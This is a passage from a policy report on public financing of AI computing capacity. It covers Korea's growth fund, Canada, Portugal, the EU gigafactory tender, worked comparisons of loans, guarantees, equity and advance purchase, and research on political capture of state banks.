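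The state could bear most of the financial risk while holding a minority of the votes. In September 2025 the government said KDB could provide up to 2.5 trillion won through its cheap loans for semiconductor investment. If KDB lent the company 2 trillion won, public bodies would have supplied about 88% of the money. A lender can protect itself with covenants, promises in the loan contract that give it stated remedies if the borrower breaks them. A covenant reserving GPU-hours for universities would probably be worth more to the Korean state than its 29% of the shares.

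The project company, KOACC, broke ground in August 2026. It aims to have 15,000 AI chips by 2028 and to offer some computing time in 2027 from an existing Samsung data centre. *South Korea Joins the Global GPU War* (Han, 2026) reports that the parties were still discussing who the first users would be when construction began. The number of chips may also change. A ministry official told Money Today (2026) that 15,000 was a planning target and that a joint venture makes it easier to respond to demand.

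The ministry says it will give discounts and vouchers to small firms, start-ups and researchers. But it does not set the company's prices, and some shareholders have reasons to keep them high. Naver Cloud, Kakao and KT sell their own computing services, and a cheap public centre could take their customers.

### Cheap money for Naver and Hyundai

The fund's loan to Naver was much simpler. In April 2026 the fund agreed to lend the company 400 billion won at between 3% and 4% interest, with 340 billion coming from the bond-financed half and 60 billion from KDB. The loan helps Naver expand its data centre in Sejong and buy GPUs for its language model and search engine. The Asia Business Daily's *National Growth Fund Provides 400 Billion Won Low-Interest Loan* gives the project's total cost as 922.1 billion won, so Naver paid for more than half.

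The regulator justified the loan as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology companies. That is a real public aim, and Naver may well pursue it. But Naver could pay 522 billion won without the fund, so it probably could have borrowed the rest elsewhere. If commercial lenders would have charged one percentage point more, the loan saves Naver about 4 billion won a year and changes little else.

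Other lenders probably did not learn from the loan how to finance GPUs, which is how it could still have helped the market. *Big AI ambitions, cautious lenders* (Choi, 2026) found that, six months later, private lenders were hesitating over Brookfield's much larger financing for Naver because they doubted the demand for AI data centres. Naver owes the fund its 400 billion won however much the chips are used, so other banks would learn very little about that demand from repayment. The banks changed their minds anyway, and by November KB Kookmin was arranging the deal.

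In November 2026 the fund approved a larger package for Hyundai, the carmaker. A new Hyundai project company will buy about 20,000 GPUs and lease them to Hyundai, Kia and other companies in the group, which want them for self-driving cars and robots. The package totals 2.2 trillion won, according to 도 (2026), *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원* (in Korean). The fund's bond-financed half supplies 216 billion won of equity, or 49% of the shares, and lends 1 trillion won. Private institutions lend 763 billion won, and Hyundai companies provide the remaining equity.

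This half of the fund has committed about 1.2 trillion won to chips for one industrial group, nearly 70 times the 18 billion won of equity it put into the national centre. The gap will shrink if it later lends to the centre, but the Hyundai project will still have more chips than the centre plans for all its users by 2028.

Neither project is public compute in any useful sense, because the chosen user is the company itself. Hyundai's cars and robots may still bring Korea large benefits, and a group with a clear use for 20,000 GPUs is less likely to leave them idle than a public centre looking for customers. But a development bank looking for safe borrowers will find many projects like these, and a government that wants compute for universities will have to ask for it separately.

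### Canada and Portugal

Canada's industry department selects AI data centre projects, and state lenders have a secondary role. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, the department invited proposals for data centres with more than 100 megawatts of planned capacity. The Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* lists the criteria, which include economic benefits, Indigenous participation, energy, readiness and cost. The department may send a proposal to state bodies such as the Canada Infrastructure Bank or Export Development Canada, either for help assessing it or as a referral.

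This arrangement lets the ministry assess what the country needs before a lender assesses what will be repaid. Each lender can formally refuse a project, but may be less able to do so in practice if a minister has already supported it publicly. The government signs non-binding memoranda with promising developers. In May 2026, the minister for AI announced progress on a project in British Columbia by the telecoms company TELUS, though the government had not yet committed or distributed any funding (Government of Canada, 2026).

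The 100-megawatt threshold also limits who can apply. Korea's national centre has secured 40 megawatts of power, so a similar project would have been too small. A telecoms company can reach 100 megawatts, but a university consortium would probably struggle to. Canada asks developers to serve "a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", but a non-binding memorandum cannot require them to.

Portugal gives its development bank, Banco Português de Fomento, the most unusual role. The bank steers the country's part of a joint bid with Spain for a EuroHPC gigafactory at the port of Sines. In June 2026 the government approved up to €200 million for computing time in the project's first stage, which EuroHPC would match. The combined €400 million would cover about a tenth of the wider project, which the government values at around €4 billion.

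A development bank is a sensible choice for putting together a bid like this because it can talk to investors in their own terms and stays in place when ministers change. But it cannot issue permits, and EuroHPC expects a winner to start operating within 18 months. Markus Kemper, head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce, named bureaucracy as his main reservation about investing in Portugal.

After months of promoting the Sines bid, the bank's staff will also find it hard to judge a loan to the same project impartially, a risk that a normal lender avoids. Someone who did not work on the bid should assess the credit for any such loan.

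### Proposals for a new institution

Omarova wants the United States to create a federal body larger than any of these. Her National Investment Authority would combine the lending of a development bank with the ownership powers of a state holding company. She models it on the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which financed American recovery from the Depression and then the war effort. The new authority could work across fields that separate departments now cover, and finance a power station, a chip factory and a data centre together.

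She also sees the state as a natural "market contrarian", able to invest when private investors are frightened. This is a reason to set up an institution for compute before it is needed. If finance for data centres becomes scarce in 2028, a government without one will need years to create it.

American politicians have long suspected such bodies of central planning, and bills for a national infrastructure bank have repeatedly failed in Congress. Critics have a stronger case in the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which Congress abolished in the 1950s after a Senate inquiry found favouritism in its loans. An authority that both lends to a cloud company and owns part of it also has a conflict of interest. It will be slow to call in the loan because doing so would destroy the value of its shares. Omarova accepts that a corrupt or ineffective institution could do irreparable harm, and her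 proposal includes arrangements for public accountability.

In *Financing the AI Triad*, Velasco, Adan and colleagues at Oxford (2026) compared nine international funds, including the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the Green Climate Fund, to find out how poorer countries could pay for compute, data and algorithms. They recommend that independent experts review each proposal, that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, and that funders release money in stages, usually starting with 12 months.

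Some of this would not work well for a national bank. A bank owned by one government cannot cap that owner's votes at 20%, and a builder cannot stop after twelve months with a third of a data centre and wait for a review. The voting cap makes more sense for a project company such as KOACC, where it would stop one industrial group from dominating. Staged funding would suit computing time, since a research team could receive 10,000 GPU-hours, show what it had done with them and then ask for more.

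Velasco and colleagues also observe that basic infrastructure offers investors few commercial incentives, so it needs patient public money at the start. Korea's two failed calls fit that view. They acknowledge that their principles are hypotheses drawn by analogy from other fields, and that nobody has yet tested them on AI.

Korea's fund needs someone to represent researchers, whereas California's plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, starts with them. Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, provides for a consortium to plan the cluster, which would widen access to AI research and preferably sit within the University of California. A university system already judges research proposals and runs large computers, so it is well suited to allocating computing time and running the cluster. But the law does not fund the cluster, and even the planning depends on the legislature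 providing money, so CalCompute would need a lender or a budget.

### Should one body finance compute and allocate it?

Lending safely can conflict with allocating compute fairly, which is the first argument for separating the two powers. A committee that holds both can favour repayment without saying so, and the researchers who lose out will never know they were considered. The Korean regulator's complaint about KDB suggests this worry is realistic, since bankers choosing companies already lean towards those with strong finances.

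Separation also makes the subsidy visible. At full capacity, 15,000 chips supply about 131 million GPU-hours a year. If the market price is 4,000 won an hour, selling a fifth of those hours, or 26 million, to a research agency at half price costs about 53 billion won a year. If the agency pays the data centre that sum, parliament can see the cost and vote on it. If nobody covers the discount, the data centre loses a tenth of its revenue, and the bank's loan is riskier than it appears in the bank's accounts.

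The main argument against separating the lender from the agency that seeks computing hours is that the government loses its bargaining power once a company signs the loan. The company wants the loan badly until then, but afterwards it needs nothing more from the government. If a separate agency asks for cheap hours a year later, the tenant may already have leased the whole building. Two bodies can also blame each other when chips stand idle. A single institution avoids this because the people who negotiate the loan also want the hours.

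Korea's two deciding committees both consider whether to invest, so one can catch the other's mistakes about a company. Neither is responsible for choosing who will use the machines. At the computing centre, that choice is split between a ministry that issues vouchers and a company that controls prices.

It is probably better to separate the decisions and make them in the right order. Before the bank negotiates, a ministry or research agency states how many GPU-hours it wants, for which kinds of user, and what it will pay. The bank writes those hours into the finance contract. It can refuse to lend if reserving them would make the loan unsafe, and the agency then has to pay more or ask for fewer hours. Once the data centre opens, the agency chooses the users and the bank has no vote.

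A small country may not have enough specialists for two bodies. It could put both jobs in one institution with separate staff and budgets, as long as the people who choose the users do not answer to the head of lending. This is cheaper, but both teams still report to the same chief executive, and their separation might not hold in a bad year for loan repayments.

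## Choosing between loans, guarantees, equity and advance purchase of computing time

Once a research agency has said how many GPU-hours it wants, the government has to choose how to support the data centre with public money. A development bank can lend to the builder, guarantee other lenders' loans or buy shares in the project. The agency can also make an advance purchase, committing to buy a set amount of computing time before the facility is built.

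| Instrument | What the public pays at the start | When the public loses money | What the public controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The whole sum | The borrower fails and its assets sell for less than it owes | Whatever the covenants cover, until repayment |
| Guarantee | Nothing; it normally collects a fee | As with a loan, but only on the guaranteed share | Conditions it sets before signing |
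| Equity | The price of the shares | The company loses value, even if it never defaults | Votes, and perhaps a board seat |
| Advance purchase | Usually nothing | The market price of computing time falls, or the hours go unused | The hours it has bought |

With all four, the public's risk depends heavily on how long the chips stay valuable.

### Why compute is harder to finance than a road

An AI data centre has to earn back the cost of its chips quickly because chipmakers release faster ones about every two years. A lender to a toll road can wait 25 years for its money, since the road will still carry traffic then and is unlikely to face faster competitors that often.

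Estimates differ on how quickly computing hardware loses its value. EuroHPC JU, the joint undertaking behind Europe's gigafactories, gives five years as the typical write-off period in its guidance for governments. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the life it assumes in its accounts for some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving so fast. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, and CoreWeave assumed six.

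In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that companies should not assume longer lives for equipment with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that the big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The same month, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told CNBC that the company's Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model, were fully booked. He also said that when a contract for some newer H100s ended, CoreWeave rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

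Both men had money at stake, since Burry had bet against Nvidia and Intrator rents out its chips. Intrator's figures are evidence that old chips can keep earning money, but they come from a time when chips were scarce. A lender needs to know what the chips would sell for if the borrower failed, and failure is most likely when computing time is plentiful and cheap.

How long chips last matters a great deal to a lender. If €1 billion of chips lose value evenly over six years, they are still worth €500 million after three, but if they last only three years, they are worth nothing by then.

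### Loans

Suppose a development bank lends €80 million towards €100 million of chips, and the borrower repays the same amount of principal each year. The chips lose 35% of their remaining value every year. That rate is an assumption, somewhat faster than an even write-off over five years would be at first. The table compares an eight-year loan with a five-year one, in millions of euros:

| End of year | Value of chips | Owed on 8-year loan | Not covered by chips | Owed on 5-year loan | Not covered by chips |
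|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 | 65 | 70 | 5 | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 48 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 32 | 5 |
| 4 | 18 | 40 | 22 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

If the borrower fails after three years, a bank that made the eight-year loan sells the chips for €27 million and loses €23 million, almost half of what it is owed. With the five-year loan, it loses €5 million. A smaller loan of €60 million over four years would be safer still, because the chips' resale value would cover the debt throughout.

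With the shorter loan, the borrower must repay €16 million of principal a year instead of €10 million, and a new data centre may not have enough customers to cover that. A bank can partly address this with a covenant that requires the borrower to use spare revenue in good years to repay early. It can also lend separately for the building, over 15 or 20 years, so that nobody lengthens the chip loan to make the average payment look affordable.

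Many lenders rely more on a customer's contract than on the chips for repayment, as the banks behind Brookfield's Korean project do. Their loans cover 85% of the cost, so if the equipment lost 35% of its value within a year and the project had repaid little by then, the equipment would be worth less than the debt. A development bank can lend on the same basis, but it should assess the customer as carefully as the borrower and set the loan to end before the customer's contract does.

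After paying out a loan, the bank can still enforce the covenants, but its last resort is to demand early repayment, which might close a data centre that the government wants to keep open. The bank also earns only interest, even if the project does very well.

### Guarantees

The expected cost of a guarantee is the amount guaranteed, multiplied by the chance that the borrower defaults and by the share of the debt that lenders lose when it does. Suppose banks lend €250 million to a data centre and a development bank guarantees 80% of any loss. Its exposure is €200 million. If the chance of default is 10% and lenders would lose 40% of what they are owed, the expected cost is:

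€200 million × 0.10 × 0.40 = €8 million

A fee of 1% a year on €200 million for five years would bring in €10 million and cover the expected cost. If the chips sell badly and the loss on default is 70%, the expected cost rises to €14 million and the fee is too low. The expected cost is calculated as if the borrower had repaid nothing before defaulting, so it somewhat overstates the cost of a late failure.

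A guarantee that has a 10% chance of costing the public €80 million, and otherwise costs nothing, has an expected cost of only €8 million. Spreading money over many projects normally reduces the risk of a large loss, but this works less well for data centres because they all depend on demand for AI. Ten such guarantees have an expected cost of €80 million, but if all ten borrowers would fail in the same slump, the public has a 10% chance of losing €800 million at once.

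Guarantees are tempting to governments because any payment comes years later, perhaps under a different minister. A ministry can counter this by charging the expected cost to its budget on the day it signs. Lenders should also keep enough of the risk to have a reason to check the borrower properly. Under an 80% guarantee, like the one for DataVita's lenders, they keep 20% of the risk.

A guarantor has less day-to-day control than a lender because the lending banks manage the loan. Before it signs, it can still require the borrower to agree to conditions, such as reserved GPU-hours, in a separate contract. It should avoid making the guarantee depend on those conditions, because banks will not value a guarantee they would lose if the data centre gave a university too few hours.

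### Equity

Shareholders receive what is left after a company has paid its lenders. Suppose a project company has €400 million of equity and €600 million of debt, and the state buys a quarter of the shares for €100 million. If the company's assets turn out to be worth €700 million, the lenders can still be repaid in full, but the state's stake falls to €25 million. If the assets are worth €1.4 billion, the stake doubles to €200 million.

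Equity suits a project that could make very large profits, because a lender would bear much of the risk and collect only interest. It suits a start-up designing a new chip better than it suits a data centre with one tenant on a fixed rent.

Unlike roads, chips need replacing after about five years, and raising money for new ones can dilute the state's stake in the company. If the company is worth €400 million by then and sells €400 million of new shares to pay for the chips, a state that buys none falls from 25% of the votes to 12.5%. A government that buys equity to keep control should plan from the start to buy more shares when the chips are replaced.

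Several partners usually share that control. In the planned Spanish gigafactory at Móra la Nova, near Tarragona, the telecoms company Telefónica, the builder ACS and the bank Santander will together hold 47% of the project company, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *Telefónica, ACS y Santander controlarán el 47 % de la gigafactoría* (2026). The bid also includes the Spanish state technology investor SETT, the Catalan government and the AI company Multiverse Computing, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). A partner in such a group needs allies to win votes, and those allies may want the highest price for computing time.

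### Advance purchase

An advance purchase is the only one of the four that gets users computing time directly. The builder can show the contract to its banks as proof of future revenue, and the public pays nothing if the data centre never opens.

In return, the public takes on the risk that computing time gets cheaper. Suppose an agency agrees to buy 10 million GPU-hours a year for five years at €2.50 each, a total of €125 million. If the market price falls from that level by 25% a year, it reaches about €0.79 in the fifth year, and the agency could have bought the same hours at each year's market price for about €76 million. It has paid €49 million more in exchange for certainty, and perhaps for a data centre that would not otherwise have been built.

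The contract can reduce this loss by setting a price that falls each year on a fixed schedule. Banks can still lend against those payments because they know the amounts in advance. Tying the price to the market would protect the agency better, but it would make the revenue uncertain again, which would defeat much of the purpose of buying in advance.

The agency also pays for hours that go unused, so if researchers use only 80% of what it has bought, each hour they use costs 25% more. The agency should buy less than it expects to need, or secure the right to resell unused hours.

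If a government wants computing time for universities, advance purchase is usually the best choice, because loans, guarantees and equity help finance a data centre without securing any time on it. A loan or guarantee makes more sense when a sound project has customers but domestic banks are too small or inexperienced to finance it. Equity is worth its extra risk mainly when the state wants a say in who owns the company later.

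### The EU's 17% formula

The EU is trying advance purchase on a large scale. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the Union either pay up to 17% of the cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure or promise to buy computing time of the same value. Either way, one or more member states must at least match the Union's contribution. The consortium of companies and other bodies that builds and runs the gigafactory pays for everything else, including the running costs.

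Article 12b(13) makes the public's share of computing time proportional to its share of the infrastructure cost. For €3 billion of computing infrastructure at the 17% cap, with the states matching exactly, the sums are:

- The Union contributes €510 million and receives 17% of the computing time.
- The member states contribute €510 million and receive another 17%.
- The consortium covers the remaining €1.98 billion and can sell 66% of the time.

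The public gets a better deal than these figures suggest. "Computing infrastructure" covers chips, memory, networking, software and rack cooling, but EuroHPC JU's guidance excludes the building. If the consortium spends another €1.5 billion on the building, power and staff over five years, the public pays about 23% of the total cost for 34% of the time. Each 1% of capacity costs the public €30 million, while the consortium would have to recover about €53 million from its other customers for the same amount. The low price helps researchers but makes the project harder to finance.

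If the Union chooses to pay for equipment, it owns its part of the machines for at least five years. If the consortium then takes them over, it owes the Union computing time equal to their remaining value. That time will probably not be worth much. If €510 million of equipment kept 10% of its value, the Union would receive €51 million of extra time.

According to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy think tank Open Future, the only public support in the EU's 2026 gigafactory tender is the purchase of computing time. The consortium therefore has to raise the whole €3 billion upfront and receives the public's €1.02 billion later, as revenue.

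EuroHPC JU planned to compensate for the delay by adding the project's cost of capital to the price. If that cost is 8% a year and the Union pays in five equal instalments, €510 million becomes about €128 million a year, or €639 million in all. For a government that can borrow at 3%, those payments are worth about €585 million at the start, so buying computing time costs it €75 million more than paying for equipment. The extra cost is reasonable if the project has more than about a 13% chance of failing before it delivers anything and the public would recover nothing from the equipment. For a safer project, paying at the start is cheaper.

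EuroHPC's guidance also allows public buyers to pay early for computing time if the consortium provides a bank guarantee. This gets money to the builder sooner, but the consortium has to find a bank willing to guarantee a refund.

### What the first phase buys

The tender divides the gigafactory projects into two lots and each project into two phases, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*. Lot 1 supports up to four projects, each with up to €100 million from the EU in phase one and €400 million in phase two. Lot 2 supports up to three larger projects, each with up to €200 million in phase one and €800 million in phase two.

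The table assumes that each chip, with its share of the servers and networking, costs €40,000, so a full Lot 1 project costs €3 billion, as in the example above. It also assumes that states match the EU's contribution exactly.

| Stage | Minimum chips | Infrastructure cost | EU and state money | Public share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1, phase one | 25,000 | €1.0 billion | €200 million | 20% |
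| Lot 1, both phases | 75,000 | €3.0 billion | €1.0 billion | 33% |
| Lot 2, phase one | 40,000 | €1.6 billion | €400 million | 25% |
| Lot 2, both phases | 100,000 | €4.0 billion | €1.36 billion | 34% |

In phase one, the public would buy a fifth to a quarter of the computing time, well below the 34% the regulation allows. The share would be even smaller if chips cost more than €40,000 each, or if the €100 million also has to cover the consortium's cost of capital.

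The EU has committed only the €1 billion for phase one. Open Future points out that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's post-2027 budget. A bank deciding on a loan in 2027 can therefore count on revenue from the first phase but should treat revenue from the second as uncertain.

National funding is uncertain too. Spain and Portugal have committed €200 million for the first phase, and Spain another €50 million for the second, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). The EU's contribution cannot exceed the states' own, so €50 million would secure at most €50 million of the €800 million available for a Lot 2 project. The two governments would have to commit €750 million more to receive the full amount.

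### From 76 proposals to a postponed deadline

In June 2025 the European Commission counted 76 proposals for AI gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 countries (*Overwhelming response as 76 respondents express interest in the European AI Gigafactories*, 2025). It later gave the total as 77. These were informal expressions of interest and did not commit anyone to spend money.

A year later, The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* reported that only about ten groups were likely to bid, with at most one from each country. At least two were reconsidering because the EU might make the project much smaller. The Commission had also postponed its criteria several times. Some of the fall from 76 was inevitable once companies had to join forces and raise money, but a builder that has reserved land and electricity cannot wait indefinitely for the criteria.

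The tender finally opened on 30 July 2026, with bids due on 12 November. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Large consortia often submit at the last moment, so the lack of bids three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of a lack of interest. The extension suggests that some bidders were not ready. The Spanish group was far from meeting the timetable in September, and a month later Spain and Portugal still had not agreed on a joint project.

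On 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for Lot 1 again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the extension was meant to give member states time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The regulation required those commitments before the tender opened, although EuroHPC's guidance let states without an adopted budget make provisional ones. Bidders were therefore preparing multibillion-euro offers without knowing how much some governments would buy. Consortia that had already entered a bid or draft in the system had to re-enter it.

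Lot 2, which covers sites in Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain, closed on 3 December as planned. The next day, Jornal de Negócios' *Portugal quer rede elétrica preparada para gigafábrica de IA até 2028* (2026) reported that the Portuguese government was reserving grid capacity because it expected "at least one" Portuguese bid. The number of bids was not yet public.

This history suggests that a government should secure its budget before inviting bids, because a promise to buy helps a builder only if banks believe the government will keep it. It does not prove that advance purchase fails. Much of the delay came from coordinating 18 governments with different budget calendars, which one country buying computing time for its own universities would avoid.

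### Who buys the rest of the computing time?

A gigafactory that sells a fifth of its computing time to the public in phase one has to find customers for the other four-fifths. The tender lets global companies, including "hyperscalers" (giant cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google), serve as anchor customers (large early customers whose contracts make others more willing to finance the project). Open Future found that the services these companies run there "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty" that apply to the gigafactory.

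Open Future objects that the companies big enough to make a gigafactory viable are likely to be those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. The tender requires bidders that depend on a few large customers to present a "time-bound strategy" for finding others in Europe, but bidders have a practical reason to accept hyperscalers as customers. Data centre operators in Europe already lease much of their new space to hyperscalers because those contracts pay back the investment faster.

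A further problem is additionality, meaning whether public money adds capacity that would not have been built without it. On one day in November 2025, Microsoft and Google together committed more than €14 billion to data centres in Portugal and Germany, according to Mobile Europe. Companies that can invest on this scale do not need public help to obtain computing capacity in Europe. If one of them takes most of a gigafactory's capacity, the public money has probably secured little beyond the public's own share of computing hours.

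That could still be worthwhile if the hours are cheap and the hyperscaler leaves on time. The regulation gives the EU and the paying governments a veto over access agreements with foreign companies that raise concerns about EU security or autonomy. But they will find it hard to refuse a tenant once the building is finished and the banks want to be repaid. A better safeguard would be for the first contract to require a hyperscaler renting 60% of the capacity at the start to give up a fixed part of it each year. Banks might then lend the operator less, and the government could make up the difference by buying more time itself.

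### What the European Investment Bank could add

The EIB, the EU's development bank, has so far been an adviser. Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that it signed a memorandum with the Commission on 4 December 2025, agreeing to help groups that had answered the informal call turn their ideas into projects that banks would finance. The Commission described this as "paving the way for potential EIB co-financing", which leaves the EIB free to refuse financing.

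An EIB loan would address the main weakness of advance purchase: the money comes late. In the €3 billion example, the Union and the states would together pay about €255 million a year for five years. At 5% interest, those payments could repay a loan of about €1.1 billion, if other customers covered the running costs. The consortium would have that money at the start, but would still need €1.9 billion for the computing infrastructure, plus the cost of the building.

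The loan would also bring back a risk that advance purchase had removed. If the gigafactory shut down two years after opening, the public buyers would stop paying, but the consortium would still owe the EIB about €700 million. The EIB would have to recover it by selling ageing chips, perhaps in competition with other lenders. A government that owned shares in the project would lose money on those too. Anyone combining these instruments should add up the public's total potential loss from a single failure, since each institution will normally report only its own exposure.

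The EIB's advice also creates a conflict of interest. The regulation requires EuroHPC to appoint a financial institution to check whether each bidder's business plan is sound. The EIB has the skills for this, but it should not judge plans that its own advisers helped to write. As with Portugal's development bank at Sines, separate staff should decide on any later loan. They should first ask what private banks would offer once the public purchase contract is in place.

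## How politicians and favoured firms have steered state banks

Separating a development bank's lenders from its advisers helps only if the lenders can refuse a project that a minister or a powerful company wants. Economists have used loan records to test whether political and business interests influence lending by state-owned banks. Most of these studies cover commercial banks, but two of the most detailed are about BNDES, Brazil's development bank.

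### Connected firms in Pakistan

Some of the best evidence of political capture comes from Pakistan. *Do Lenders Favor Politically Connected Firms?* (Khwaja and Mian, 2005) uses records of every corporate loan in the country from 1996 to 2002, covering more than 90,000 firms. It counts a firm as connected if one of its directors had stood in a national or provincial election. Connected firms borrowed 45% more than other firms and had a 50% higher default rate.

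Khwaja and Mian also compared what the same firm borrowed from state and private banks, because politicians might own larger and riskier firms. Only the state banks favoured connected firms. They lent a firm even more when its politician won an election after losing the previous one.

The government appointed these banks' boards, which controlled promotions and transfers, so a loan officer who refused to lend to a politician's company risked being moved to a worse job. Khwaja and Mian estimate that the favouritism cost Pakistan between 0.3% and 1.9% of GDP a year. The higher figure includes a rough estimate of the output lost to bad investments, so it is much less certain than the figures on borrowing and default.

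### Cheaper credit in Italy

In Italy, state banks favoured some firms by charging them less interest. Sapienza (2004), in *The effects of government ownership on bank lending*, compared the interest rates that 85 banks charged almost 7,000 companies between 1991 and 1995. All the banks could see the same credit score for each company. After allowing for differences between the banks, state banks charged the same or very similar firms 0.44 percentage points less than private banks did. That saves a firm €44,000 a year on €10 million of borrowing.

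Most of these firms did not need the help. On average they used less than 14% of the credit that private banks had already offered them. The largest fifth of firms received a discount of about 0.55 points and the smallest fifth about 0.41, although small firms usually find it harder to borrow.

To look for party influence, Sapienza identified the party of the chairperson at 36 state banks. Borrowers paid slightly less interest in provinces where the chairperson's party was strong. The difference was only 0.09 percentage points between a province where the largest party won 52% of the vote and one where it won 7%. Sapienza concludes that patronage explains the overall pattern best. Her figures could also be explained by bank managers with little reason to seek profit giving large companies good terms, rather than patronage.

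### Lending before elections

Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and banks*, compared state and private banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. In the 19 emerging markets, state banks raised their lending in election years by about 11% of their total loans, relative to private banks in the same country. In the median country, this was 0.5% of GDP per state bank per election. The result was weaker in some alternative samples, where it could have been due to chance.

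He found no election effect in the 17 developed economies, but not every government that wants to finance compute can rely on that result. Korea was one of the emerging markets in his data, and he left out Britain and Canada because the state owned none of their ten largest banks. Many of the state banks in the developed economies belonged to regional governments, which may care more about local elections than the national ones he studied.

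Loans may become more attractive to politicians when other spending is under control. In Turkey, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020), local government budgets do not seem to have followed the election calendar since the AKP came to power in the early 2000s. Corporate lending by state-owned banks did follow it, in a pattern that varied with the province's political affiliation. A government that uses a development bank to keep AI spending out of its budget should expect politicians to be tempted to use the bank's loans in the same way.

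### Brazil: moving jobs before elections

BNDES matters far more to Brazilian industry than most development banks do to industry in their own countries. Between 1995 and 2006, about 30% of Brazil's manufacturing investment went into projects that it partly financed. Brazil's president appoints its chief executive and board and can dismiss them at any time.

Carvalho (2013), in *The Real Effects of Government-Owned Banks*, tested whether firms created jobs where the president's allies needed votes. He compared states governed by the president's allies with other states in the years before governors ran for re-election. Large firms in the industries that BNDES favoured expanded their workforce in the allied states by 6.6% to 10%, mostly one to two years before the vote. The effect was concentrated in states where the governor had won the previous election by a fairly small margin.

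An economic boom in the allied states would probably have helped other firms too. But Carvalho found no such pattern in industries that BNDES did not favour, or among firms with 200 to 500 workers, which relied less on its loans.

BNDES lending to the allied states rose by 27% over four years. Carvalho could not match individual loans to individual firms, so he inferred that loans were exchanged for jobs because both increased in the same places at about the same time. He estimates that politics affected the location of 133,000 to 201,000 jobs, or 18% to 28% of all the jobs these firms created.

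These jobs did not add to Brazil's total. Firms with sites in several states grew less elsewhere after the election, so they had mostly moved their expansion from one state to another. A development bank that counted only the jobs at the sites it financed would have missed this shift and reported a success.

Carvalho also explains why a politician might prefer a cheap loan to a tax break. A firm may not trust a promise of lower taxes for the next ten years, but it receives a loan immediately. Voters may also find the cost of a loan harder to see.

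### Brazil: cheap loans for firms that did not need them

*What Do State-Owned Development Banks Do?* (Lazzarini, Musacchio and colleagues, 2015) followed 286 companies on the São Paulo stock exchange from 2002 to 2009. Companies with BNDES loans were more profitable than those without, but this was because BNDES lent to firms that were already doing well. Comparisons of each firm with itself over time showed that the loans reduced interest costs but did not raise profits or market value. The loans also had no consistent effect on investment, so for these firms they mostly transferred money from taxpayers to shareholders.

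Political donations seem to have helped companies get BNDES loans. At the time, Brazilian firms could give money directly to candidates. Firms that donate may differ from those that don't, so Lazzarini and colleagues compared donations to candidates who narrowly won with donations to candidates who narrowly lost. Each additional donation to a winning candidate for deputy was associated with about $46 million more in BNDES loans, which would save the firm between $1.8 million and $5.5 million in interest each year. The average declared donation to a winner was about $23,000 in 2002 and $44,000 in 2006.

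BNDES did not usually lend to weak firms, though. Only 0.15% of its loans were non-performing in 2010. The bank had a skilled technical staff, and Lazzarini and colleagues do not think officials simply traded loans for donations. They suggest instead that deputies helped their donors win public contracts and concessions, which BNDES then financed.

If that is right, a bank can assess every project correctly and still serve political interests, because politicians have already chosen the projects. Korea's National Growth Fund has a similar weakness, since the government selects the megaprojects before the fund's committees consider them.

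BNDES also helped build "national champions", large Brazilian companies that could compete abroad. One was the meatpacker JBS, which took on heavy debt to buy foreign competitors, including Swift and Pilgrim's Pride. In 2011 BNDES helped rescue JBS by converting part of its debt into shares. Lazzarini and colleagues found that such rescues were unusual. But a government will find it hard to let a company fail after promoting it as a champion.

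The record is better for smaller borrowers. *What Have We Learned About the Brazilian Development Bank?* (Barboza, Pessoa and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 70 papers and concluded that BNDES loans generally raise investment, employment and exports, especially when the borrowers are small or medium-sized. Two of the four reviewers worked for BNDES. Still, their conclusion fits the results for listed companies, because a small firm that cannot borrow elsewhere has more use for a public loan than a company that can sell shares and bonds.

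### Does state ownership of banks slow growth?

*Government Ownership of Banks*, by La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, compares 92 countries to look for the effect of state ownership on the whole economy, rather than on individual firms. It measures how much of each country's ten largest banks the state owned in 1970, and how fast incomes grew between 1960 and 1995. Each additional 10 percentage points of state ownership went with growth that was 0.23 percentage points a year slower. Over 35 years, that would leave incomes about 8% lower.

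The gap shrank to 0.15–0.18 points when La Porta and colleagues allowed for schooling and the initial size of the financial system. It fell to about 0.13 when they also allowed for other kinds of government interference, and in some of those tests it could have been due to chance. Countries with more state ownership had slower productivity growth but accumulated about as much capital. This is consistent with their banks financing as much investment as banks elsewhere but choosing worse projects.

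Countries with many state banks in 1970 also tended to have insecure property rights and inefficient governments, which could have slowed growth anyway. In *Is Government Ownership of Banks Really Harmful to Growth?*, Andrianova, Demetriades and Shortland (2010) found that the negative link between state ownership and growth was not robust once they controlled for deeper causes of growth, such as institutions. Between 1995 and 2007, more state ownership was associated with faster growth. Andrianova and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between countries need not show causation, and this limit applies to their own result too.

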